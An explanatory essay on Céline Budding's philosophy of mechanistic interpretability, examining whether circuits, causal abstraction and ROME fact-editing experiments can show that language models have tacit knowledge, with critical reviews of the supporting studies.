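# Céline Budding on what mechanistic interpretability can and cannot reveal

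## What does Céline Budding study, and what does it mean to look inside a language model?

Céline Budding is a philosopher of artificial intelligence (AI) who studies how to explain the behaviour of large language models. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text. Users readily say that these systems know things, for example that Paris is the capital of France. Budding asks what that claim could mean, and what a researcher would have to find inside the model to justify it.

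Most of the relevant findings come from mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to find which internal parts of a trained network produce a behaviour, and how. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that this research makes it hard to maintain that language models are mere imitators, provided that one first has a theory of what understanding is. Budding is more cautious. In her papers and talks from 2023 to 2025, she defends one limited notion of knowledge and describes the evidence that some models have it as preliminary.

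### Career and works

Budding came to philosophy from a technical background. Her web page lists a bachelor's degree in liberal arts and sciences from University College Roosevelt in the Netherlands (2018) and a master's in computational neuroscience from the Bernstein Center in Berlin (2021). She began her doctorate at Eindhoven University of Technology in 2021, under the philosophers Vincent Müller and Carlos Zednik. In a 2025 interview with the university's magazine Cursor, *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*, she recalls having had enough of programming by the end of her master's. The Eindhoven project gave her a chance to explain existing models instead of building another.

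She now advises Dutch government organisations on using AI responsibly, including under the European Union's AI Act. 4TU.Ethics, a Dutch network for the ethics of technology, lists her employer as the Rijks ICT Gilde, a government branch that supplies technology consultants to other parts of the state. Budding was interested in regulation before she took this job. She presented one of the works below at STAND, a workshop on technical standards that scheduled a meeting of the European AI standardization committee for the following day.

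These are the main works, by Budding alone except where Zednik's name appears:

- September 2023: *Toward Cognitive Models in Explainable AI*, a talk in Belgrade based on joint work with Zednik. Explainable AI is the search for methods that show how or why an AI system produces its outputs.
- January 2024: *Assessing the performance of LLMs*, a one-page abstract on "emergent abilities" for STAND in Paris.
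- July 2024: *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, a conference paper with Zednik.
- December 2024: *What do LLMs know about language?*, an online talk for Umeå University in Sweden.
- April 2025: *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, an article in the journal *Philosophy of Science*.
- November 2025: *What do language models know when they know language?*, the doctoral dissertation.

### How a transformer gets from "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "Paris"

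The language models Budding discusses are transformers, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Budding illustrates the design with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a well-trained model completes with "Paris".

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, but for simplicity this example treats each word as one token. An embedding layer then replaces each word with a vector, a long list of numbers. Training tends to give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so the vector for "Paris" is nearer to the one for "Berlin" than to the one for "teaspoon". At this point the vector for "Tower" carries no information about the sentence it appears in, so it would be the same in a prompt about the Tower of London.

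The five vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. The attention layer moves information between words. For each position in the text, it computes how much weight to give that position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the vector at that position. The vector at "Tower" can therefore take in information from "Eiffel", and the vector at "in" can take in information from both. Older language systems often failed to keep track of long passages and produced incoherent or repetitive text. Attention is a large part of why transformers do better.

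The MLP layer works on each position separately. Leaving out some details, it changes a vector *x* into

*x* + *W*₂ *f*(*W*₁*x*),

where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are large tables of weights and *f* is a simple nonlinear function. Some researchers read this as a kind of memory. On their reading, *W*₁ holds "keys", patterns that the incoming vector may match, and *W*₂ holds the corresponding "values", the information that a match adds to the vector. If the vector at "Tower" matches a key for the Eiffel Tower, the layer adds information associated with the tower, perhaps including its location. Budding's case for knowledge in language models leans heavily on this reading.

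After the last block, the model uses the vector at the final word, "in", to compute a score for every item in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. "Paris" should get the highest probability. A chatbot adds the chosen word to the text and repeats the process until it has a full response.

The weights in all these layers start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. The training program gives the network a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction with the word that comes next, and changes the weights slightly to make that word more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris into the weights by hand.

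### Why having every weight is not enough

Anyone can download GPT-J, an open language model from 2021 with about six billion weights. With enough patience, one could follow every multiplication between the prompt and "Paris". The model would still be opaque in Budding and Zednik's sense, meaning that it would be hard to know what it does, why it does it and how it works. The arithmetic would be complete, but it would describe the model in terms of numbers rather than the towers and cities in the question.

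One can usually find out how an ordinary program works by asking the programmer or reading the comments in the code. A language model has no such programmer. Engineers design the network's overall structure and training procedure, but CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes what the finished model can do as "discovered, not designed". The weights also have no labels. A neural network typically has distributed representations, meaning that many weights contribute to one piece of information and each weight contributes to many pieces, so a search for the weight that holds the location of the Eiffel Tower would probably fail. Because of the network's nonlinear steps, the effect of one weight also depends on the values of others, so one cannot study the weights singly and add up the results.

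This matters partly because good performance does not guarantee that a network has picked up on the right things. Budding describes an example that Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues published in 2019, in which an image classifier correctly labelled pictures of horses by detecting a watermark that the pictures happened to contain. The usual tests had not exposed the problem because the test pictures came from the same collection. A language model could similarly learn from texts full of stereotypes that being male is a characteristic of doctors, much as wearing a white coat is. Someone who wanted to correct this would need to know where in the network to do so.

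### Features, circuits, interventions and benchmarks

Researchers who try to get past this opacity look for units larger and more meaningful than single weights. One such unit is a feature, which is something about the input that a network represents internally. A language model, for example, might represent a city with a pattern of activity. In image networks, Chris Olah and colleagues found nodes (the simple units that make up a network) that respond to curves. Researchers can look for a node's feature by generating artificial images that activate the node as strongly as possible and seeing what the images have in common. Budding and Zednik point out that this technique is limited because a node may be active whenever a picture shows pointy ears and still play no part in producing the label "cat".

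A circuit is a group of connected parts of a network that together carry out one identifiable step of its processing. A well-known example in language models involves induction heads, which are components of attention layers. If a text contains the name "Céline Budding" and "Céline" appears again later, an induction head picks out the word that followed "Céline" the first time and raises the probability of "Budding". Because this works for any repeated pair, it helps a model continue patterns in the prompt that were not in its training data.

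Researchers use interventions to find out whether a feature or a circuit affects a model's output. An intervention is a deliberate change to the network's internal activity or weights. Researchers can switch off the induction heads, for instance, and check whether the model gets worse at continuing patterns. Engineers are mostly interested in using interventions to correct false or outdated answers without retraining the model. Budding also wants to use them to investigate how the model works. Her example in the interview with Cursor is a model altered so that it places Paris in Italy, which is then asked about the Louvre or the Eiffel Tower. If the model now places these in Italy too, that is some reason to think that it connects the facts internally. If it still places them in France, the intervention may have changed only one stock answer.

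A benchmark is a standard set of test questions on which models are scored by their answers alone, so it requires no access to the inside of a model. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) reports that 450 researchers compiled 204 tasks for one large benchmark, BIG-bench. Larger models did steadily better on most of the tasks, but on some, scores stayed near zero and then jumped as the models grew. Researchers began to speak of "emergent abilities", while others replied that many of the jumps resulted from how the tests were scored. Budding's abstract for the Paris workshop addresses the more basic question of what would justify saying that a model has an ability such as knowledge, and takes no side in the dispute over the jumps.

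### Three grades of rule knowledge

Budding looks for an answer in a 1990 paper by the philosopher Martin Davies, who asked whether the neural networks of that time could be said to know rules. Rules here include facts as well as rules of grammar, since "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" can serve as a rule for getting from certain questions to a certain answer. Budding's article is mainly about facts. Following Davies, she distinguishes three ways a system can be related to a rule.

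The strongest is explicit representation. A traditional question-answering program might have a database containing the statement "Paris is the capital of France". When a user asks for the capital of France, the program retrieves the statement and uses it to answer. Neural networks have no such store of statements, so Budding agrees with the usual view that they lack explicit knowledge.

The weakest is mere conformity, in which behaviour matches a rule, whatever processing produces it. For example, a network might sort pictures of cats and dogs without error. Its behaviour would fit the rule that pointy-eared animals are cats and floppy-eared animals are dogs. If all the cats in the pictures also had slitted pupils and all the dogs had round ones, it would fit a rule about pupils equally well. A picture of a floppy-eared dog with slitted pupils could show which rule the behaviour fits. Budding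 argues that this would improve the description of the behaviour but would not explain what inside the network causes it.

Tacit knowledge lies between these. In Davies's sense, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule when the rule describes an internal structure that causes the system's behaviour, even though the rule is not written out in the system. For example, a small network that completes prompts about sights in Paris and Berlin might answer "Paris" to both "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". If one internal mechanism handles every prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the network tacitly knows where the tower is. A second network might give exactly the same answers because it has memorised each prompt separately. Budding would say that the second network conforms to the rule without tacitly knowing it. Researchers could tell the two networks apart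 by intervening on them. Altering the shared mechanism should change all the Eiffel Tower answers, while altering one memorised pair should change only one answer.

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from the study of human language. English speakers follow rules of grammar that they can rarely state, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* explains that philosophers introduced the term to distinguish this from ordinary knowledge, such as knowing that Chicago is the largest city in Illinois. Whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge is controversial, because a speaker may lack the concepts needed to formulate the rule, and on many accounts one cannot know something without having the concepts involved. Budding acknowledges the dispute and sets it aside. She keeps the term because Davies and others use it, and she is interested in whether such structures exist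 in language models and explain what the models do. Davies thought that networks with distributed representations could not meet his conditions for tacit knowledge, but Budding relaxes one of them and argues that transformers can meet the revised conditions.

### Budding's three questions

Budding's work raises three questions about what research on the inside of language models can deliver.

- Does finding a structure inside a model explain what the model does? Budding and Zednik answer that it can, if the resulting account both reproduces the behaviour and shows where to intervene to change it, though they leave open whether the methods will work on very large models.
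- Can such findings show that a model knows or understands anything? Budding holds that there is compelling but preliminary evidence that some models have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, and makes no claim that this amounts to a stronger form of knowledge.
- Are test scores enough to establish what a model knows? Budding's answer is no, because one should attribute knowledge on the basis of a model's internal processing and representations, and behaviour alone does not reveal these.

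## Does finding a circuit explain what a model does?

Budding and Zednik judge explanations of AI systems by what people would need to trust those systems. They start from the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, which they read as requiring that humans can accurately describe a system's behaviour and control it. A bank, for instance, should be able to predict whether its credit-scoring system will treat women and men equally. A carmaker whose vision system misses cyclists should know what to change inside that system. Budding and Zednik argue that most methods in explainable AI help with prediction or control, but not both.

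### Explaining from the top down and from the bottom up

"Top-down" methods start from a system's behaviour, much as cognitive psychologists do. One well-known example is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation). Suppose that a network turns down a loan application. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the network's score for each and fits a simple formula to the results, such as

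score ≈ *a* + *b* × income − *c* × debt.

The sizes of *b* and *c* indicate how much income and debt mattered to this decision. The formula is reliable only for applications similar to this one. Researchers can approximate the network's behaviour as a whole by extracting a decision tree, a series of simple questions that leads to the same outputs.

A formula or a decision tree can match a network's outputs and still misdescribe their causes. For example, the tree might use income while the network relies on postcodes that correlate with income. The tree would predict well as long as the correlation held, but the bank could not use it to find where in the network to intervene.

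"Bottom-up" methods start from the parts, as neuroscientists often do. Budding and Zednik's example is feature visualisation, which uses artificial images to find the feature a node responds to. Researchers can then switch that feature on or off. But the images are often hard to interpret, and knowing what each node responds to does not show how the nodes work together. Someone with a full catalogue of these images might still not be able to predict how the network would classify a new photograph.

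Budding and Zednik propose that explainable AI should instead aim for what cognitive scientists call a cognitive model, which is a simplified description of the processing behind a behaviour. The model has to reproduce the behaviour, and its parts have to correspond to something in the system, so that it also shows where to intervene.

They describe two ways to arrive at such a model. One, which the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer called "tools-to-theories", is to borrow an algorithm engineers already use for a similar task and look for traces of it in the system. The other is functional analysis, the philosopher Robert Cummins's term for dividing a complex ability into simpler ones until each can be matched to a physical part.

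In the abstract for their 2023 Belgrade talk, Budding and Zednik wrote that cognitive models "remain elusive" in explainable AI, and proposed mechanistic interpretability as a possible missing link. The 2024 paper adds causal abstraction analysis, which tests whether a simple causal model and a network respond alike when researchers change matching parts of each. The paper claims only that the developers of these two methods seem to be adopting the strategy of cognitive modelling, perhaps without intending to.

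### Induction heads and the knock-out test

Budding and Zednik illustrate functional analysis with in-context learning, which they describe as a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. They treat it as one component of next-word prediction and identify it with induction heads.

In the earlier example, "Céline" is A and "Budding" is B. To find B when A appears again, the induction head relies on another attention head in an earlier layer. That head copies information about each token into the next position, so the vector at B also carries the information "preceded by A". At the second A, the induction head gives most of its weight to positions that carry this information. One of them holds B, so the induction head raises B's score. If B's probability was 10%, raising its score by 2 multiplies its odds by *e*² ≈ 7.4 and brings its probability to about 45%.

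This account also predicts mistakes. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines how models predict the opening of a Harry Potter book, where "Mrs Dursley" appears before "Mrs Potter". Once induction heads had formed during training, the models got worse at predicting "Potter" because they gave more probability to a repeat of "Dursley".

Budding and Zednik write that researchers found induction heads in a toy model and then verified, by knocking them out, that the heads were responsible for in-context learning in "the original LLM". The original studies support a weaker conclusion. The 2021 study that Budding and Zednik cite, by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, worked out the mechanism in models with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers. The knock-out tests that fit Budding and Zednik's description are in a 2022 paper and were done on small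 models.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. After induction heads formed, the difference was about 0.4 nats, so the correct token typically got about one and a half times as much probability at the later position. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all of this difference appeared to come from induction heads. Knocking out the heads also reduced the difference in small models with MLP layers, but the researchers considered the evidence that induction heads were the main cause in those models only suggestive.

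Their evidence was causal in small models but mostly correlational in full-scale ones, for which they had no knock-out results. The main evidence in the full-scale models was that induction heads formed at the same point in training as in-context learning sharply improved. They point out that some other change at that point could have produced both.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ran knock-out tests on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples in a prompt illustrate. For example, the output of function-vector heads on a prompt that lists words with their opposites can make a model produce opposites on another prompt whose examples are uninformative. To knock out a head, Yin and Steinhardt replaced its output with its average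 output over many prompts. They then gave each model ten examples of a task and one new question.

Removing function-vector heads made the models much worse at these tasks. Removing induction heads also hurt performance somewhat, but mainly because some heads perform both functions. When Yin and Steinhardt left the strongest function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing heads at random. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, however, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew.

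So there is now causal evidence about induction heads in larger models, but it concerns predicting later tokens in a text. Budding and Zednik had in mind learning from examples, for which function-vector heads matter more. Their example therefore illustrates how researchers using functional analysis may treat two abilities as one and credit both to the same part. It does not show that the strategy fails, since interventions also exposed the mistake. Yin and Steinhardt observed that many function-vector heads behaved like induction heads earlier in training, and they speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps models acquire the more complex one.

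### A causal abstraction test with numbers

Causal abstraction analysis starts from a hypothesis about the steps a network goes through. Suppose a network correctly adds three numbers, X, Y and Z. It might add X and Y first and then Z, or Y and Z first and then X. Both procedures give the same answers, so we can't tell which one the network uses from its answers alone.

The Stanford AI Lab, where much of this method was developed, explains it using the hypothesis that a network that adds three numbers, X, Y and Z, starts by adding X and Y. Given 1, 3 and 5, the hypothetical procedure computes the intermediate sum 4 and the output 9. Given 4, 5 and 6, it computes 9 and then 15. The researchers then rerun the procedure on 1, 3 and 5 but replace the intermediate sum 4 with the 9 from the second run, which changes the output to 9 + 5 = 14.

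They then do the same to the network. They choose a node that might hold the intermediate sum, record its activity while the network processes 4, 5 and 6, and insert that activity while it processes 1, 3 and 5. An output of 14 counts as a match. If the output stays at 9, the node probably plays no part in the sum. If the node held Y + Z instead, the swap would replace 8 with 11 and the output would be 1 + 11 = 12.

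One match is limited evidence, so researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs. The share of swaps that give the predicted output is called the interchange intervention accuracy. A network can answer every ordinary question correctly and still score badly on this measure, which would mean that it doesn't reach its answers in the hypothesized way.

The method appeals to Budding and Zednik because a successful hypothesis meets both of their requirements. It reproduces the network's answers and identifies a place where a change has a predictable effect.

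### Budding and Zednik's own doubts

Budding and Zednik give several reasons why this may not work in practice. A behaviour may not be localised, and if many layers contribute to it, the explanation may be too complicated to be useful. Changing one part may also cause "catastrophic interference", which damages the network's other abilities. They also worry about scale. It is easy to list the ways of adding three numbers, but there may be far too many candidate models of something like next-word prediction. They suggest that tools-to-theories could narrow the search, as it has in cognitive science.

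The first two worries have some basis. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, note that when a network spreads information over many components, disabling a few can affect processing throughout the network, which makes the results of a knock-out hard to interpret. They also cite studies in which researchers deactivated many attention heads without much observable effect. As for scale, Yin and Steinhardt showed that knock-out tests are feasible in models with billions of parameters. But they also found that the relative importance of the two kinds of head changed with size, so an explanation that is correct for a small model may not hold for a large one.

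### When does a pattern of activity represent something?

An explanation of this kind usually involves the claim that part of a network represents something, such as a sum or a city. One could object that the activity is only correlated with that thing. In the slides *What are representations for?* (2022), the philosopher Rosa Cao separates two notions of representation that are easy to confuse. Neuroscientists often call a pattern of activity a representation because it varies with something of interest. Philosophers and psychologists often mean something that plays a particular role in the system, such as standing for an object or carrying information for a user.

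Millière and Buckner use a pond to illustrate the difference between carrying information about something and representing it. If someone throws block letters that spell a word into the water, a sufficiently good instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. They list three conditions that mainstream theories set for a pattern in a network to count as a representation. The pattern must carry information about the thing represented, it must influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and the network must be able to misrepresent the thing. Training a second program to read information out of a network's activity tests only the first condition.

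In her dissertation, Budding adopts Cao's own account, representational pragmatism, for its clear conditions on when a pattern is a "genuinely explanatory" representation. According to Cao, a pattern is a real representation, with no further fact needed, if we can identify it, find it again on other occasions, and manipulate it to produce the effects we would expect of such a representation.

For example, suppose researchers find a pattern that appears whenever a model processes a prompt about France. They record it during "The capital of France is" and insert it while the model processes "The capital of Germany is". The pattern passes Cao's test if the model then answers "Paris" and inserting the pattern has similarly appropriate effects in other prompts. If the pattern reliably appears with France but inserting it changes nothing, it is like the ripples in the pond.

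Cao's account fits well with Budding and Zednik's emphasis on intervention. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, classify Cao as a pragmatist both about what a representation is about and about which physical pattern carries it. The drawback is that if two ways of dividing up a network's activity are equally useful for manipulating it, Cao's account seems to give no reason to count only one as real.

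### Many circuits for one behaviour

This has happened in practice. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit.

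They found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations as a combination of logical steps. They also tested two candidate algorithms with swaps like those in the addition example. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

These were toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks, but larger networks had more. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

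Many of these explanations satisfy both of Budding's requirements, so the requirements do not single one out. One response is to accept this, because each explanation correctly predicts the network's answers and the effect of a swap in the place it identifies. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that a network has a single true decomposition. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. They also cite Budding and Zednik on the value of behavioural evidence.

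They compare this with biology, where scientists study the same organism at the level of cells, organs or ecosystems without contradicting each other. However, the comparison does not cover the cases that Méloux and colleagues found, in which explanations with the same purpose and level of detail were in conflict about which steps the network goes through. This may not matter to an engineer who only wants to change the output. It matters more for Budding's claims about tacit knowledge, which depend on whether one shared mechanism or several separate ones cause a model's answers.

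### Alignments that fit anything

A related objection applies specifically to causal abstraction. In the addition example, a single node held the intermediate sum. In most networks the sum would be spread over many nodes, so researchers first apply a transformation that gathers it into a few variables. They swap the values of those variables and then reverse the transformation. Most studies allow only linear transformations, such as rotations.

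In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without such a limit, and under technical assumptions they consider reasonable, one can perfectly align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it. In one of their experiments, the task was to complete a text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the right answer is "Juana". With non-linear transformations, they achieved 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on language models with random weights, which had not learned anything. The transformations were therefore performing the computation that the hypothesis attributed to the network.

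Sutter and colleagues say their proof relies on a form of extreme overfitting and does not guarantee that the alignment would work for new inputs. This is not a reason to dismiss their experiments, in which they scored the transformations on examples they had not used to fit them.

Budding and Zednik's requirement that a model reproduce behaviour rules out the algorithm as a model of an untrained network, regardless of the results of the swaps, because the algorithm answers "Juana" and the untrained network does not. But if a network solves the task, the requirement cannot distinguish between correct algorithms, because they all reproduce the network's answers. With a flexible enough transformation, any of them could also pass the intervention test. To exclude these cases, Budding and Zednik would need to limit how complicated the transformation may be, and their paper does not propose a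 limit. One option is to allow only linear transformations, which in the "Juana" task came close to a perfect match only once the network was fully trained. But there is evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, and a linear test could miss it.

### Conclusions that go beyond the tests

Even a well-chosen intervention may support a weaker conclusion than the one researchers draw from it. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims about the inside of models, taken from 50 papers. Roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence for them. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to unsettled terminology, not unreliable results. In a typical case, a paper describes "the" circuit for a behaviour when its tests show only that changing this circuit affects the behaviour, on average, for the prompts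 tested. Other circuits might be able to produce the same behaviour, and the effect might disappear with different prompts. They point to earlier work in which edits to a model stopped working when researchers rephrased the question.

This objection is easier for Budding to answer, at least in principle. She and Zednik ask for predictions of a system's behaviour in general, so an account that held only for the prompts used to find it would fail their own standard. Their reading of the induction-head studies did not meet that standard, since it extended a result about small models to large ones. Yin and Steinhardt came closer by identifying function-vector heads using 26 tasks and then measuring how removing those heads affected 19 other tasks.

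## Can looking inside a model show that it knows or understands something?

A researcher can find a mechanism inside a model and predict its effects without any reason to call it knowledge. Budding connects mechanisms to knowledge through Martin Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge. This is the middle grade of rule knowledge, in which a rule describes an internal cause of behaviour.

### Davies's three conditions

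Budding explains the conditions with the toy network that completes prompts about sights in Paris and Berlin.

The condition of semantic description requires the network's inputs and outputs to represent something. Budding thinks language models meet it easily, because words conventionally refer to things. We can also use the semantic description to identify which inputs belong together. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" concern the same fact, while a prompt about the Brandenburg Gate concerns a different one.

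The main condition, causal systematicity, requires the processing to follow the same grouping. One mechanism, which Davies calls a causal common factor, must handle every prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and another must handle every prompt about the Brandenburg Gate. These mechanisms don't have to be interpretable to people.

Syntactic structure, which here has nothing to do with grammar, connects the other two conditions. It requires that inputs with the same meaning share a physical property, such as a unit that is active whenever the prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower, and that this property cause the network to use the right mechanism.

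These conditions help with an objection that the philosopher W. V. Quine raised in 1970 against Noam Chomsky's account of tacit knowledge of grammar. Many sets of rules fit what a speaker says, so how could we tell which set guides the speaker? Davies's answer is to intervene. Suppose a researcher changes one mechanism in each of two networks so that it produces "Berlin" instead of "Paris":

| Prompt | Both networks before the change | Network with a common factor, after | Network that memorised each pair, after |
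|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is located in | Paris | Berlin | Berlin |
| To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to | Paris | Berlin | Paris |
| The Brandenburg Gate is located in | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin |

### Is it enough for inputs to be similar?

Davies thought networks with distributed representations could not meet the syntactic condition. The pattern of activity for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may differ from the pattern in "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns share no property, nothing ensures that the same mechanism handles both, so the network cannot be causally systematic either.

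Budding replies that the shared property does not have to be identical. Her weaker version of the condition is met if the embedding layer gives nearby vectors to inputs with similar meanings, which guides those inputs towards similar processing.

This change is reasonable, since a mechanism can respond to a range of vectors. But similarity alone does not show that the network correctly separates the inputs that belong to one mechanism from those that belong to another. The vectors for "Paris" and "Berlin" are also close together, and the network has to treat those words differently. Budding acknowledges that it is hard to confirm that similar inputs take the same path, and cites fact-editing experiments as indirect evidence. So the case for the weaker condition depends on the same experiments as the case for causal systematicity.

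For some inputs, Budding may not need the weaker condition. A transformer's embedding layer gives "coffee" the same vector in both phrases, apart from any information about position. Because attention doesn't use later tokens, two prompts that begin with "The Eiffel Tower" have identical vectors at "Tower" in every layer. The weaker condition matters when the wording differs, such as when one prompt names the tower and another only describes it.

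### How to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Budding's main evidence comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022). They studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, and the larger GPT-J. Budding's article mentions only GPT-J.

They first used a method called causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal activity. They then added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer, "Seattle". Finally, they ran the noisy version again but restored the original activity at a single position and layer. The effect of that activity is

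P(Seattle, with noise and one state restored) − P(Seattle, with noise).

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. MLP layers at this position contributed up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

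To test this, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats an MLP layer as a memory of keys and values. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, ROME takes the layer's typical activity at the end of "Eiffel Tower" as the key, *k*\*. It then searches for a value, *v*\*, that makes the model answer "Rome" while changing its general description of the tower as little as possible. Lastly, it changes the layer's table of values, *W*₂, so that *k*\* produces *v*\*. The new output for any key *k* is

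*W*₂*k* + *s*(*k*)(*v*\* − *W*₂*k*\*),

where *s*(*k*) measures how much *k* overlaps with *k*\*, adjusted to protect the keys that the layer commonly uses. For *k*\* itself, *s* is 1 and the output is exactly *v*\*. A key with *s* = 0.2 gets a fifth of the change, so an edit can spill over to other subjects.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false facts, 7,500 for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J. In the first two rows of this table, a success means the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The last row covers similar subjects that the edit should not affect, so a success there means the true answer remains more probable.

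| Prompts | GPT-2 XL, before | GPT-2 XL, after | GPT-J, before | GPT-J, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited prompt | 22.2% | 100.0% | 16.3% | 99.9% |
| Paraphrases | 24.7% | 96.4% | 18.6% | 99.1% |
| Similar subjects | 78.1% | 75.4% | 83.0% | 78.9% |

On another dataset, GPT-2 XL's accuracy on unrelated facts was 24.2% both before and after the edits. Meng and colleagues considered this a poor test of damage, because an edit is most likely to affect facts about similar subjects.

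After the edit, the new answer carries over to paraphrases, and the model's answers about most other facts stay the same. Budding argues that this is largely what one would expect if the edit had changed a causal common factor. She is cautious because neither score is perfect, which may mean that some edits missed the common factor or that the same nodes were involved in several facts.

The unedited models already scored far below 100% on similar subjects, and the edits lowered those scores by only 2.7 and 4.1 points, so the low scores are less of a concern than they seem. The paraphrase scores make the edits look more uniform than they were. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompts, but by only 62.7 on paraphrases.

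### Did the edit find a mechanism or create one?

If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, that should be the best place to edit it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) with 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They traced each fact and then edited it at several layers.

The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits tended to work slightly less well for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). At every layer tested except the last, ROME achieved on average more than 96% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability.

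Hase and colleagues got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with other editing methods and when they scored paraphrases. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. They still see value in tracing, which helped to show that MLP layers matter at the end of the subject's name. But they see where a model carries information as a separate question from where one can best change its answer.

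Budding discusses this study and accepts that tracing may not reliably locate causal common factors, which could also extend over several layers. But the study raises a more serious problem for her argument, which treats successful edits as evidence that the edited layer was already working as a common factor. ROME searches for whatever value produces the new answer. If this also works in layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact, a successful edit does not show that the layer handled the fact beforehand, because the edit itself may have created the common factor.

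The paraphrase scores do not settle whether the model is causally systematic, because the paraphrases all kept the exact wording of the subject and so passed through the position where ROME makes its change. If a model memorised a separate completion for each phrasing in its later layers, a strong enough change at the end of "Eiffel Tower" could override all of these completions at once and make the model look causally systematic. A better test would disable the suspected mechanism without steering the model towards any particular answer. If the mechanism is a common factor, the model should lose all its answers about the Eiffel Tower's location and keep those about the Brandenburg Gate.

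Meng and colleagues also report a limitation that Budding does not discuss. The models store "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. These sentences state the same fact, so on Budding's criterion one mechanism should handle both. The edits are therefore at most evidence that the models have tacit knowledge of a one-way rule from the landmark to the city.

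### If Paris moves to Italy, does the Louvre follow?

In her interview with Cursor, Budding describes a more demanding test than a paraphrase. A researcher edits a model to place Paris in Italy, then asks it where the Louvre is. The new answer follows from the edit only when combined with the fact that the Louvre is in Paris.

Researchers call such consequences ripple effects. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark for them and found that prominent editing methods often failed to update related facts. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), models did worst on questions that required combining two facts. In a separate study with questions of two to four steps, performance generally fell as the number of steps grew. *ChainEdit* (2025) still treats the logical consequences of an edit as the hardest kind of ripple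 effect.

ROME's design makes this unsurprising. It attaches the new information to the end of the word "Paris", but the prompt "The Louvre is in the country of" does not contain that word. If the model has stored "France" directly with the Louvre, the edit does not affect its answer.

Cohen and colleagues got their best results by stating the new fact in the prompt and leaving the weights unchanged, so the failures do not show that models are unable to connect facts. The failures also do not refute Budding's claim about tacit knowledge, because Davies requires a common mechanism only for inputs that fit the same pattern. A model could tacitly know that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris without tacitly knowing the general rule that a landmark is in the same country as its city. In the interview, Budding says only that passing the Louvre test might support attributing some form of knowledge, and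 she does not make it a requirement.

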